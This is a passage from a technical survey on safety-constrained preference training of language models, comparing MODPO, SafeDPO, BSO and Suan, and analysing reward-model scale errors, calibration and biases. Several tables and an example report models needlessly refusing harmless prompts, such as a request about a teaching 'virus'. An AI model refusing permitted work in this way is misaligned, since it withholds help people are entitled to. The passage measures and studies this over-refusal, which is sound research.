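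The constraint makes sense only if each prompt has some safe response that the reference model might give. Kim and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the optimum for a finite penalty $C$ on unsafe responses approaches the constrained optimum as $C$ grows. Their bound shows that the penalty need not be huge. If helpfulness rewards span 5 points, beta is 0.1 and the reference model gives safe responses at least 1% of the probability, a penalty of about 6.2 keeps the probability of an unsafe response below 0.1%. In MODPO, with a safety reward of 0 or −1 and beta rescaled to match, this penalty corresponds to a weight of about 0.14 on helpfulness. As that weight approaches zero, with beta still rescaled, MODPO's optimum approaches that of the hard constraint, where no amount of helpfulness makes up for harm.

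On the drain question, MODPO favours the chemical cleaners once the weight on helpfulness exceeds 0.75, whereas SafeDPO never favours them if an annotator marked that answer unsafe. If the annotator marked both answers safe, SafeDPO does not use the harmlessness gap of 3 and trains towards the cleaners. SafeDPO's preference therefore depends on where annotators draw the line between safe and unsafe. It also does not learn which of two unsafe answers is worse.

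SafeDPO then adds a constant margin on mixed pairs. With $h = 1$ for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, the loss on the altered pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(G_\theta - \Delta\,(h^- - h^+)\big)\big]$$

Kim and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ leaves the optimum unchanged, because the target gap on a mixed pair is already infinite and adding a finite number to it makes no difference. The margin still affects training that stops early. At their default of $\Delta = 10$ and a beta of 0.1, a mixed pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.99995, and the weight falls to 0.5 only when the difference in log-ratios reaches 100. They warn that a very large $\Delta$ suppresses unsafe responses so strongly that the model can degenerate, and helpfulness fell when they set $\Delta$ to 50.

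### How much the swap contributes

Kim and colleagues trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. In the table, public reward and cost models measure helpfulness and the share of safe answers on the dataset's test prompts. Helpfulness is scaled so that the supervised model gets 0 and DPO on helpfulness gets 10. The last column shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts, such as how to kill someone in a video game, that each model refused at least partly. Safe RLHF is the reinforcement learning baseline, and SACPO trains for helpfulness and then safety.

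| Method | Helpfulness | Safe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 10.0 | 37.6% | 0% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 0.5 | 75.7% | 4.0% |
| DPO, only pairs with a safe winner | 9.1 | 49.8% | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO gave the highest share of safe answers and was slightly more helpful than Safe RLHF, but it refused harmless questions about four times as often. Training took 1,388 seconds, compared with about 35,200 for Safe RLHF including its reward and cost models. With the same settings, models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters gave safe answers 95.5% to 97.9% of the time.

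The helpfulness figures depend heavily on the judge. Five human annotators marked 94% of SafeDPO's answers as safe and 50% as helpful, almost the same as Safe RLHF's 93% and 50%. They marked 43% of the supervised model's answers as safe and 87% as helpful. GPT-4 instead rated SafeDPO as more helpful than the supervised model, at 8.1 out of 10 against 4.3. It tends to rate a harmful answer as unhelpful even when it answers the question, whereas the annotators had instructions to ignore harm when they judged helpfulness.

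Kim and colleagues also separated the margin from the swap by adding the same margin to DPO on the original, unswapped helpfulness labels. The resulting loss is MODPO's with a safety reward of 0 or −1.

| Pairs used in training | $\Delta$ | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, original labels | 0 | 10.0 | 38.6% |
| All, original labels | 10 | 9.2 | 51.6% |
| Only pairs with a safe winner | 0 | 9.0 | 50.5% |
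| Only pairs with a safe winner | 10 | 8.8 | 62.1% |
| SafeDPO's altered pairs | 10 | 4.9 | 97.2% |

A margin of 10 doesn't turn the model firmly against unsafe answers, because each pair has one label and the margin changes only how strongly the pair trains the model towards its labelled winner. When the winner is unsafe and the loser safe, a margin of 10 cuts the pair's starting weight to 0.00005, which is close to deleting the pair. Also deleting the pairs with two unsafe responses brings the share of safe answers to 62.1%, and swapping the labels of the unsafe-winner pairs instead of deleting those pairs raises it to 97.2%. These runs are good evidence that MODPO's margin can't be relied on to reverse a preference when the data contain no opposing labels.

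### A finite penalty and stronger weights

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, object that Kim and colleagues introduced SafeDPO's margin as a heuristic and did not derive it from the objective. They start instead from the penalized reward $r - C s$, where $s$ is 1 for unsafe responses and $C$ is finite. People's labels reflect $r$ alone, so the usual steps give

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(G_\theta - C\,(s^- - s^+)\big)\big]$$

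The formula is the same as SafeDPO's, with $C$ in place of $\Delta$, but Nguyen and colleagues derive it for the original helpfulness labels, whereas SafeDPO applies it to swapped ones. So they have derived the MODPO loss for a 0 or −1 safety reward, the version that reached only 51.6% in Kim and colleagues' test, although they conclude that they have recovered SafeDPO as a special case.

The practical version of BSO swaps and drops the same pairs as SafeDPO, because a large $C$ makes training unstable. The swap already represents a very large penalty, so keeping a margin on the swapped pairs counts safety twice. The criticism of SafeDPO is fair in that the hard constraint doesn't determine $\Delta$, but it applies equally to $C$ in the practical version of BSO.

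The more substantial change is to the shape of the loss. BSO, short for Bregman Safety Optimization, is a family of losses that match the model's probability ratios to those of the optimal safe model. All its members have the same optimum in theory, but they weight pairs differently. Let $z$ be the expression inside $\sigma$ and $R = e^{-z}$. The logistic loss gives a pair the weight $R/(1+R)$, which never exceeds 1. Nguyen and colleagues prefer

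$$W(R) = \frac{R^{\lambda+1} + R^{-\lambda}}{4}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a setting of the loss, not the Lagrange multiplier in constrained DPO. The weight is 0.5 at $R = 1$, as in DPO, and grows without limit as the model ranks a pair worse. With the paper's values of $C = 30$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the formula gives a mixed pair a starting weight of about $10^{15}$, so stability must depend on gradient clipping and the optimizer. The weight also rises again when the model already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, reaching about 1.8 at $z = 10$, which would make the problem of unbounded gaps worse.

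On PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, automatic scorers rated BSO's answers more helpful and safer than those of SafeDPO, Safe RLHF and SACPO, with both Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. Nguyen and colleagues show these results only as plots. The smaller model did best at $C = 30$, where it was slightly safer than the same model trained with SafeDPO, but it became less safe at $C = 40$ and above. Helpfulness and safety both collapsed when $\lambda$ reached 0.6. BSO may well improve on SafeDPO, but it needs careful tuning.

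### A constant with the opposite sign

In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) make broader objections, most of which also apply to MODPO. Training rarely reaches the optimum that justifies these losses, so they think the gradient during training matters more. DPO's gradient weight depends on how far a pair has moved from the reference model, not on how probable the responses are. DPO's built-in penalty acts only on differences within pairs, so the preferred response can lose probability along with the rejected one. The theory also assumes that the reference model generated the responses, which is often false.

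They therefore design the gradient directly and give up the link to the RLHF optimum. The Suan loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y^+|x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^-|x) + \tau\big) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y^+,\,y^-\}} \log\cosh\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\log \tfrac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)$$

The first term compares the two probabilities without the reference model. The second pulls each response separately back towards its original probability, which keeps both from falling together. The constant $\tau$ has the opposite sign to SafeDPO's margin, so training weakens sooner on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. With the paper's settings of $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the second term's pull never exceeds 0.05. If training could adjust each response separately, the two terms would balance at a finite gap, with the winner at least seven times as likely as the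 loser, whereas DPO with one label per pair would keep widening the gap.

Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on Alpaca, then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF. For DPO and IPO, they used safe responses as winners and unsafe ones as losers. The table shows their results averaged over the eight models. Quality is the rating from 1 to 5 that a language model gave the responses on AlpacaEval. Harmful answers are the share of HarmBench prompts that produced unsafe output, and needless refusals are refusals of harmless prompts in OR-Bench.

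| Method | Quality | Harmful answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.3 | 39.6% | 1.9% |
| DPO | 3.9 | 4.8% | 31.7% |
| IPO | 4.3 | 26.3% | 4.0% |
| SafeDPO | 3.2 | 5.1% | 20.6% |
| Suan | 4.4 | 11.6% | 4.0% |

Models trained with Suan kept the quality of the supervised models and refused few harmless requests. When a user asked how to make a harmless virtual virus for teaching, the DPO and SafeDPO versions of Mistral-12B refused, but the Suan version explained the steps. However, the claim of superior safety is overstated, since Suan's models gave harmful answers more than twice as often as those trained with DPO or SafeDPO.

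The comparison also puts SafeDPO at a disadvantage. Cherednichenko and Klypa chose Suan's settings using some of the benchmarks they report, but kept the published defaults for the other methods. They trained adapters on compressed models at a learning rate of 0.0002, whereas Kim and colleagues used 0.000001. A margin of 10 that works at the lower rate could easily damage the model at a rate 200 times higher. SafeDPO's quality score ranged from 2.1 on Gemma-2 to 4.0 on Qwen-3.

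## What happens when the added reward has the wrong scale or a bias

MODPO's guarantee assumes the true reward for the added objective. In practice, the margin comes from a reward model, and the reward model's errors enter the loss too. Suppose harmlessness is the added objective and the reward model's score is

$$\hat r_2(x,y) = a\,r_2(x,y) + f(x) + e(x,y)$$

Here $a$ is an error in scale, $f(x)$ is a shift shared by every response to a prompt, and $e(x,y)$ is an error on one response. With enough labels, the implicit gap settles at

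$$G = w\,g_1 + (1-w)\big[a\,g_2 + e(x,y^+) - e(x,y^-)\big]$$

### How each error reaches the trained model

Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt has no effect, because the amount cancels when the loser's reward is subtracted from the winner's. A reward model that takes 5 points off every answer to a question about chemicals therefore produces the same language model as one that doesn't. A shift does affect methods that compare scores with a fixed limit. Constrained DPO, for example, requires the average cost to be at most zero, so shifting the costs changes which models meet the requirement.

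A wrong scale changes both the weights and beta. Suppose the two objectives have equal weights and the reward model doubles every harmlessness score. The combined reward is then

$$0.5\,r_1 + 0.5 \times 2\,r_2 = 1.5\,\big(\tfrac{1}{3}\,r_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,r_2\big)$$

Dividing both this reward and the KL penalty by 1.5 leaves the optimum unchanged, so the optimal model is the one for weights of 1/3 and 2/3, with beta reduced from 0.1 to 0.067. In general, the effective weight on helpfulness is $w/(w + a(1-w))$, and the effective beta is $\beta/(w + a(1-w))$.

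The table applies this to the drain question, where answer A scores 1 higher than answer B on helpfulness and 3 lower on harmlessness. The nominal weights are equal and beta is 0.1.

| Scale factor $a$ | Effective weight on helpfulness | Effective beta | Target log-ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.18 | +3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.13 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −10 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.067 | −25 |
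| 10 | 0.09 | 0.018 | −145 |

A wrong scale matters less if a developer trains at many weights and picks a model by its behaviour, because the effective weights still run from 0 to 1. However, they bunch together. If $a$ is 10, nominal weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become about 0.02, 0.06, 0.13 and 0.29, so the sweep has no model with an effective weight between 0.29 and 1.

An error $e$ in the added reward for one response multiplies that response's odds against any other response by $\exp\big((1-w)\,e/\beta\big)$. With $w = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.5 multiplies the odds by $\exp(2.5)$, or about 12. Lowering $w$ to 0.1 raises this factor to about 90, while keeping $w = 0.5$ and raising $\beta$ to 0.5 reduces it to about 1.6.

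Such errors usually affect more than one response. Suppose the reward model adds 0.5 to any answer that opens with a warning, whether or not the rest of the answer is safe. If the reference model opens 5% of its answers to a prompt with a warning, and those answers are otherwise no better or worse than the others, the optimal model opens 39% of its answers that way.

Errors in the added reward do damage when they are systematic and affect only one response in a pair, such as extra credit for a warning that the other response lacks. Random errors do less harm. If they are independent across responses, a network that treats similar pairs alike will largely average them out.

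### Why the preference labels cannot correct the margin

Real human labels for helpfulness can't counteract bad harmlessness scores, because the loss uses those labels only to estimate helpfulness. With correct scores, the margin on the drain question is −1.5 and the implicit gap settles at −1, so the expression inside $\sigma$ is $(-1 + 1.5)/0.5 = 1$. This predicts that 73% of labellers choose A, which they do. With doubled scores, the margin is −3 and the gap settles at −2.5, so the expression is $(-2.5 + 3)/0.5$, which is again 1.

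Both models fit the labels equally well, as the proposition by Zhou and colleagues implies, and held-out helpfulness labels wouldn't distinguish them either. Training on more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong target.

A finite network can cancel an error in the margin only by reproducing it in its own log-ratios. Random noise is hard to reproduce, so a noisy margin should raise the training loss, and a developer might notice. If the margin is instead biased toward long or apologetic answers, the network can easily reproduce the bias, and the loss may not rise.

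Labels can offset a reward model's errors when both measure the same quality. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) trains a reward model on the preference labels and uses its score gap $h$ only to weight each pair in the DPO loss. The weight depends on a coefficient $c$, which is above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for easy ones. If many labellers judge a fairly close pair with a true gap of $g$, the weights move the target to $g + (c-1)h$, so the labels still count in full. When the reward model's scores strongly contradict a label, Rho gives the pair its ordinary DPO weight, because the label may be wrong or adversarial and the formula would otherwise give the pair a very large weight. This safeguard would make little sense in MODPO, where a strong contradiction between the added reward and the label may be a real conflict that the margin is meant to resolve.

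### The labelled reward has a scale too

Even with perfect harmlessness scores, it would be unclear what equal weights mean. MODPO infers the labelled gap from how often labellers choose each response, which depends on how carefully they choose as well as on the responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who pick the better response with probability $\sigma(\kappa\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true reward gap and $\kappa$ is the annotation quality (beta in the paper). At $\kappa = 0$ the labels are random, and as $\kappa$ grows they become perfect. We can infer only the product $\kappa\,\Delta r$ from the labels.

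Suppose the true helpfulness gap on the drain question is 1. Annotators with $\kappa = 1$ choose answer A 73% of the time, while more consistent annotators with $\kappa = 4$ choose it 98% of the time, which leads MODPO to infer a gap of 4. At equal weights, the target implicit gap rises from −1 to $0.5 \times 4 - 1.5 = +0.5$, so the trained model favours the chemical cleaners even though the answers and nominal weights are the same.

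If the margin reward model learned from preference labels, its scale also depends on how often its annotators agreed. The BeaverTails annotators agreed about equally often on helpfulness and harmlessness, so the two scales were probably similar. When a fixed rule turns ratings into labels, the labelled reward has no finite scale, and its influence depends on when training stops.

### Normalizing the scores

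A common remedy is to give the rewards a similar spread before combining them. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens without this step in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. It proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the training signal is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of their sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. MODPO's target gap is also a weighted sum, so the objective whose weighted gaps vary most influences it most.

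Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the trained model returned a simple English sentence with no Japanese. Their method, MO-GRPO, divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group of responses before adding the rewards together. It slightly raised both scores, and GPT-4o mini preferred its translations to the original model's in 68.8% of cases, compared with 35.6% for GRPO.

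MO-GRPO beat GRPO in all five combinations of model and target language. The accuracy and readability scores only partly explain these wins, since MO-GRPO's highest win rate, 88.8%, came from a Qwen model whose scores had barely changed.

For MODPO, dividing the added reward by the same number across the whole dataset is safer than using a different divisor for each prompt, because a different divisor also changes the reward's effective weight. For example, if every answer to a request for a poem is harmless, their scores will differ only slightly and at random. Dividing by that small spread would make those differences count as much as the difference between a safe and a dangerous answer to another prompt.

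*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) computes each reward's mean and standard deviation on responses from the supervised fine-tuned model, then keeps them fixed throughout reinforcement learning. The same procedure would suit margins, except that the mean cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's.

A better divisor for the added reward than its overall standard deviation is the typical difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. The overall standard deviation includes variation between prompts, which cancels in the margin. Suppose average harmlessness varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3, while responses to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1. The overall standard deviation is then about 3.2, and dividing by it makes the margin about a third as large as intended.

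Measurements by Razin and colleagues suggest that differences in scale matter in practice. They divided rewards by their overall standard deviation and measured the reward gap between two responses on UltraFeedback. The gap averaged 1.01 for reward models with an explicit scoring layer and 0.81 for implicit rewards. Normalized this way, an implicit reward would have about a fifth less influence at the same weight.

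The labelled objective has no scores to normalize, but a developer can roughly estimate its scale from the implicit reward gaps of a DPO model trained at $w = 1$, measured on held-out pairs. A developer who sweeps the weights will usually train this model anyway. The estimate varies with how long the model is trained.

Normalization can also be a mistake. If almost all the responses in a dataset are safe, their harmlessness scores may differ mainly because of noise, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies that noise.

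### Calibrating on held-out pairs

Calibration sets the scale from labels instead of from the spread of the scores. A reward model is calibrated on pairs if labellers prefer a response 73% of the time when the score gap implies a 73% chance that they will, and likewise for other probabilities. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) defines this formally and measures miscalibration with the expected calibration error. To compute this error, one sorts the predictions into bins, finds the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each by bin size.

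In MODPO, calibration puts both rewards in the same unit, the log-odds of a labeller's choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that fine-tuned transformers are almost always overconfident. Overconfidence in a margin reward model multiplies its rewards by a factor above 1, so the added objective gets more weight than the developer intended.

Platt scaling is a simple correction. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on users' conversations, fits the confidence in a comparison as $\sigma(k\,d + b)$, where $d$ is the score gap. If the two responses are in random order, $b$ should be zero by symmetry, so only $k$ has to be estimated. Suppose a score gap of 2 implies that labellers will prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time, but on held-out pairs they prefer it only 73% of the time. Then $k$ is 0.5, and the developer should halve the scores before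 computing margins. Around 500 labelled pairs with gaps of this size would give $k$ to within about 10%. The labels must be about harmlessness, since helpfulness labels can't show whether harmlessness scores have the right scale.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* attributes miscalibration to Bradley-Terry training, which it says leaves the absolute scale of the rewards unconstrained. Strictly, the Bradley-Terry model leaves only the offset unconstrained, but one label per pair isn't enough to determine the scale either, so the paper's advice to recalibrate is sound.

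According to the guide, the right correction can also vary between prompts, which one global fit can't capture. For example, where a reward model predicts 73%, labellers might agree 83% of the time on chemistry questions and 63% of the time on insults. With equal numbers of each, the pooled calibration looks perfect, but the score gaps should be about 1.6 times as large for chemistry and about half as large for insults.

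*InfAlign* (2024) provides some evidence of variation between prompts. It scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and found miscalibration that differed from prompt to prompt. However, it counts a reward model as calibrated only if a response's score matches its rank among the reference model's responses. A reward function could predict every labeller's choice with the right probability and still be miscalibrated by that definition.

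Calibration varies widely between models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a calibration error on RewardBench of 26.7% for Qwen-2.5-32B, and of 10.6% and 5.2% for two trained reward models of the same size. These errors were measured on sorting responses into bad, normal and good, so they don't translate directly into an error in a margin.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* tested public reward models on RewardBench 2, where each model picks the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. This relationship was among the strongest for safety and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, so a reward model's accuracy is a somewhat better guide to its calibration when the margin is for harmlessness than for many other objectives. The paper leaves the effect of calibration on fine-tuning to future work.

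### Length and other biases

Rescaling never changes which of two responses scores higher, so it can't remove a bias towards some feature of the text. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists many such biases in current reward models, including preferences for agreement with the user, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also lists biases towards paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!".

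Length bias is the best-studied case. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and reward for public reward models on RewardBench 2, even though their developers had tried to remove length bias. For one of the models, a further correction increased the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44.

*PIKA* (2025) found a similar correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five responses each, but concluded that length is not the dominant factor. The preferred responses were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest response won on 30.8% of prompts. Chance would give 20%, so length was still noticeably associated with winning.

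These figures don't measure the bias in a margin, because a correlation across a whole benchmark includes differences between prompts, which cancel in the margin, and because some longer answers really are better. But a small bias is enough to matter. If a harmlessness reward model adds 0.005 per token, an answer with 100 extra tokens gets an undeserved 0.5, which is the twelvefold error described earlier. A developer who knows the size of this bias can subtract it from the scores in advance, as with a length penalty.

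Changing the objective weight may not reduce the bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that longer responses are over-represented among the winners in preference datasets, so the labels for the main objective can have the same bias as the margin. If the labelled reward and the added reward are each 0.5 too high for a long answer, the combined bias is $0.5w + 0.5(1-w) = 0.5$ at every weight $w$.

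The paper mainly warns that correcting one bias can push training towards another. In the MultiPref experiments, an overly strong length penalty made answers shorter but increased their use of Markdown. In the closed-form optimum, each bias multiplies a response's odds by its own factor, and removing one leaves the others unchanged. The shift towards another bias is therefore more likely to come from how far and in which direction training moves the model than from the optimum itself.

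The choice of response pairs can cancel some biases. *CHARM* (2025) shows that reward models overrate responses from particular language models, and reduces this bias by calibrating against human ratings from Chatbot Arena. A bonus for one language model's style largely cancels out of the margin if that model wrote both responses in a pair, but remains if the responses come from different models.

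### Scoring heads, implicit rewards and public reward models

The margin can come from a language model with a trained scoring head, from the implicit reward of a DPO model, or from a public reward model. A scoring head is a linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of a response into a number. An implicit reward is proportional to beta, so scoring responses with a beta of 0.5 when the DPO run used 0.1 would make every margin five times too large.

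The table shows how often each type of reward ranked held-out pairs correctly in Razin and colleagues' comparison, averaged over six models with one to eight billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Scoring head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Similar responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
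| RewardMATH | Similar responses | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics in another style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

They traced the difference to how each type of reward learns. When training raises a winner's score, a scoring head also raises the scores of responses with similar internal representations, which usually means similar content. An implicit reward rises only when the winner's own tokens become more probable, which makes other words in the same places less probable. A paraphrase uses those other words, so its reward can fall.

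In a small test, scoring heads and implicit rewards were both trained to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. Both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the scoring heads were still always right, while the implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) also found lower accuracy on held-out data from the same distribution. Accuracy fell when the reward had to be a sum over tokens, and again when it was measured relative to a reference model. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, removing the reference model did not eliminate the gap in accuracy.

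These results favour a scoring head when the margin reward model has to score responses it wasn't trained on, especially rewordings of familiar content. But after training on UltraFeedback, implicit rewards were ten points more accurate than a scoring head on mathematics and code.

Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of the margin in MODPO, using the safety task with synthetic labels. In the first, they took the harmlessness margin from an implicit reward, and in the second, from a scoring head. In the third, they swapped the datasets so that the margin came from helpfulness instead. All three gave similar Pareto fronts, and none was consistently better.

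This is good evidence that MODPO can produce a useful range of models with either type of reward, but the test was easy. The margin reward models were trained on the same dataset as MODPO, so they hardly had to generalize. Comparing fronts is also a poor way to detect scale errors, because a wrong scale mostly moves each model to a different point on the front. Two versions could have almost identical fronts but produce quite different models at $w = 0.4$.

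A developer who uses a public reward model avoids training one, but cannot control its scale, its biases or the range of responses it can judge. In *PIKA*, replacing one public reward model with another lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 only from 31.0% to 29.9%. That experiment used the reward models to choose winners and losers, which requires only a ranking. Margins also depend on the size of the gaps between rewards, so replacing the reward model could change a model trained with MODPO considerably more.

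### Over-optimization on fixed responses

Reinforcement learning searches for responses with high scores, and some of the highest scores are high because of errors in the reward model. If a harmlessness model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the most overrated of 1,000 responses will score about 1.6 too high. A reinforcement learning algorithm that samples that response will make it more likely and so sample it more often. MODPO avoids this search because it scores only the responses in the dataset.

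In theory, MODPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the same rewards, so errors in the rewards shift that optimum in both cases. In practice, MODPO is protected from these errors because its dataset contains only a few responses to each prompt, so training never reaches that optimum. The drawback is that nothing checks the model's new responses during training.

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared the two approaches on helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The PPO baseline maximized an equally weighted sum of three normalized rewards.

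| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 |
| PPO | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 |

PPO raised helpfulness the most but made the model less honest and less truthful than before training, even though the rewards were normalized. The paper attributes this to combining the rewards into one number, but that can't be the whole explanation, because MODPO also optimizes a weighted sum and improved all three scores. Helpfulness may have been the easiest reward for PPO to raise, and different weights might have prevented the declines.

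Over-optimization, in which quality falls while the training objective keeps improving, can happen even when a model trains on fixed responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC, none of which uses a separate reward model during training. A language model can learn a bias from its training pairs and then greatly exaggerate it in its own answers. The MODPO models that copied whole Wikipedia passages did this with a bias in the factuality scores, although the factuality model never scored their answers during training.

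Low loss and accurate scores on the dataset are therefore not enough to show that a MODPO model is good. Tsoi and Dönmez recommend examining the length, repetition and scores of the text that each model generates, partly because length and repetition distorted the reward-model scores in their UltraFeedback experiments. People or an independent reward model should score the text, because a language model that has learned the margin reward model's biases will get higher scores from that reward model.

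## What happens when the objectives disagree: tests of 2026

On the drain question, one answer is better for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and the objective weight determines which one MODPO moves the model towards. A developer needs to know how often the objectives disagree across a dataset, because two that rarely disagree may not need a trade-off. In September 2026, Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether two measurements that take little compute could predict the outcome before any MODPO training. They also trained models at eleven weights on safety data, which shows how well the weight controls the result.

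### Two measurements before training

The first measurement is the conflict rate, the share of response pairs on which the two objectives prefer different responses. It excludes pairs tied on either objective and uses only the dataset's own scores. The second is the correlation between scores on the two objectives. The reference model answers 400 prompts, and the public reward model ArmoRM scores each answer on both objectives. A low conflict rate and a high correlation should each mean that one model can improve on both objectives.

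Tsoi and Dönmez trained LoRA adapters on Llama-2-7B for HelpSteer and on Alpaca-7B for UltraFeedback. Helpfulness was always the labelled objective. They added four objectives from HelpSteer, where people rated the responses, and three from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated them. They used ArmoRM to score the trained models' answers. Training was short, and for UltraFeedback it used only about 3,200 of 345,000 pairs.

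Verbosity appears twice in the table because the tests included training towards longer answers and training towards shorter ones. The last two columns give the number of weights at which both mean scores were better than the reference model's. The first of these columns is for ordinary decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and the second adds controls against repetition.

| Added objective | Conflict rate | Correlation | Both better, ordinary decoding | Both better, repetition control |
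|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.03 | 0.98 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence | 0.07 | 0.91 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Complexity | 0.20 | 0.10 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Verbosity (longer) | 0.23 | −0.16 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Verbosity (shorter) | 0.77 | 0.16 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Honesty | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Instruction following | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Truthfulness | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

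Tsoi and Dönmez count gains more strictly for ordinary decoding. They count a gain on complexity at two weights and no gain for shorter answers at any weight, apparently because the other gains were too small to be clear.

With ordinary decoding, the HelpSteer results broadly follow the conflict rate. Correctness and coherence improved together with helpfulness at every weight, while shorter answers traded off against it. But when helpfulness was paired with correctness, raising the weight on helpfulness slightly lowered its score, from 0.702 at a weight of 0.1 to 0.668 at 0.8. These two objectives agree on 97% of pairs, so every weight gives nearly the same ranking of responses. At low weights, the model learns mainly from the margin reward model, which may give a cleaner signal than one label per pair.

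### Long and repetitive answers on UltraFeedback

All three UltraFeedback objectives had correlations above 0.8 with helpfulness, yet no model improved on both objectives with ordinary decoding. In 13 of the 15 models, both scores fell below the reference model's. A real conflict should instead raise one score while lowering the other.

A simpler cause may be that the trained models wrote long, repetitive answers. The reference model's answers averaged 234 words, while the trained models' averaged between 599 and 972, and at least 88% of the trained models' answers repeated some sequence of four tokens. Tsoi and Dönmez therefore generated new answers from the same models with a penalty on tokens that had already appeared and a ban on repeating any four-token sequence. The UltraFeedback answers became 59% shorter on average, and their scores rose by 0.14 for helpfulness and 0.13 for the added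 objective. The HelpSteer answers became about half as long, but no objective's average score changed by more than 0.04.

Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that the new results fit the measurements much better, but the scores in their appendix support this for only two of the three objectives. With repetition control, both instruction following and honesty improved along with helpfulness at every weight, although honesty gained less than 0.02. Truthfulness still fell, from 0.595 to between 0.543 and 0.574, while helpfulness rose from 0.442 to about 0.55, which looks like a real trade-off.

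Repetition control also changes the results on HelpSteer. Models trained towards longer answers now beat the reference model on both objectives at every weight, up from only one weight before. The conflict rate still separates shorter answers from everything else, but it doesn't identify truthfulness, whose rate is slightly lower than those of complexity and longer answers. The correlation does worse, because the objective with a correlation of −0.16 succeeded and one with 0.81 failed. Eight settings with one training run per weight provide too little evidence to choose a threshold for either measurement.

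Beating a lightly trained reference model on both objectives is also a weak test. Among the models trained towards longer answers, helpfulness rose from 0.652 to 0.670 as the weight increased from 0.1 to 0.9, while verbosity fell from 0.602 to 0.558, so a developer would still have to choose which objective to favour.

ArmoRM scored both sets of answers, so the test can't show whether the shorter UltraFeedback answers were better or ArmoRM merely gives repetitive answers lower scores. As Tsoi and Dönmez say, an independent evaluator would have to settle this.

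Reducing the training length limit from 2,048 tokens to 512 left about a third of the HelpSteer pairs and half of the UltraFeedback pairs. The shorter limit weakened the HelpSteer results, where correctness and helpfulness improved together only at weights up to 0.4, but it mostly raised the UltraFeedback scores with ordinary decoding.

### Reversing the sign of the margin

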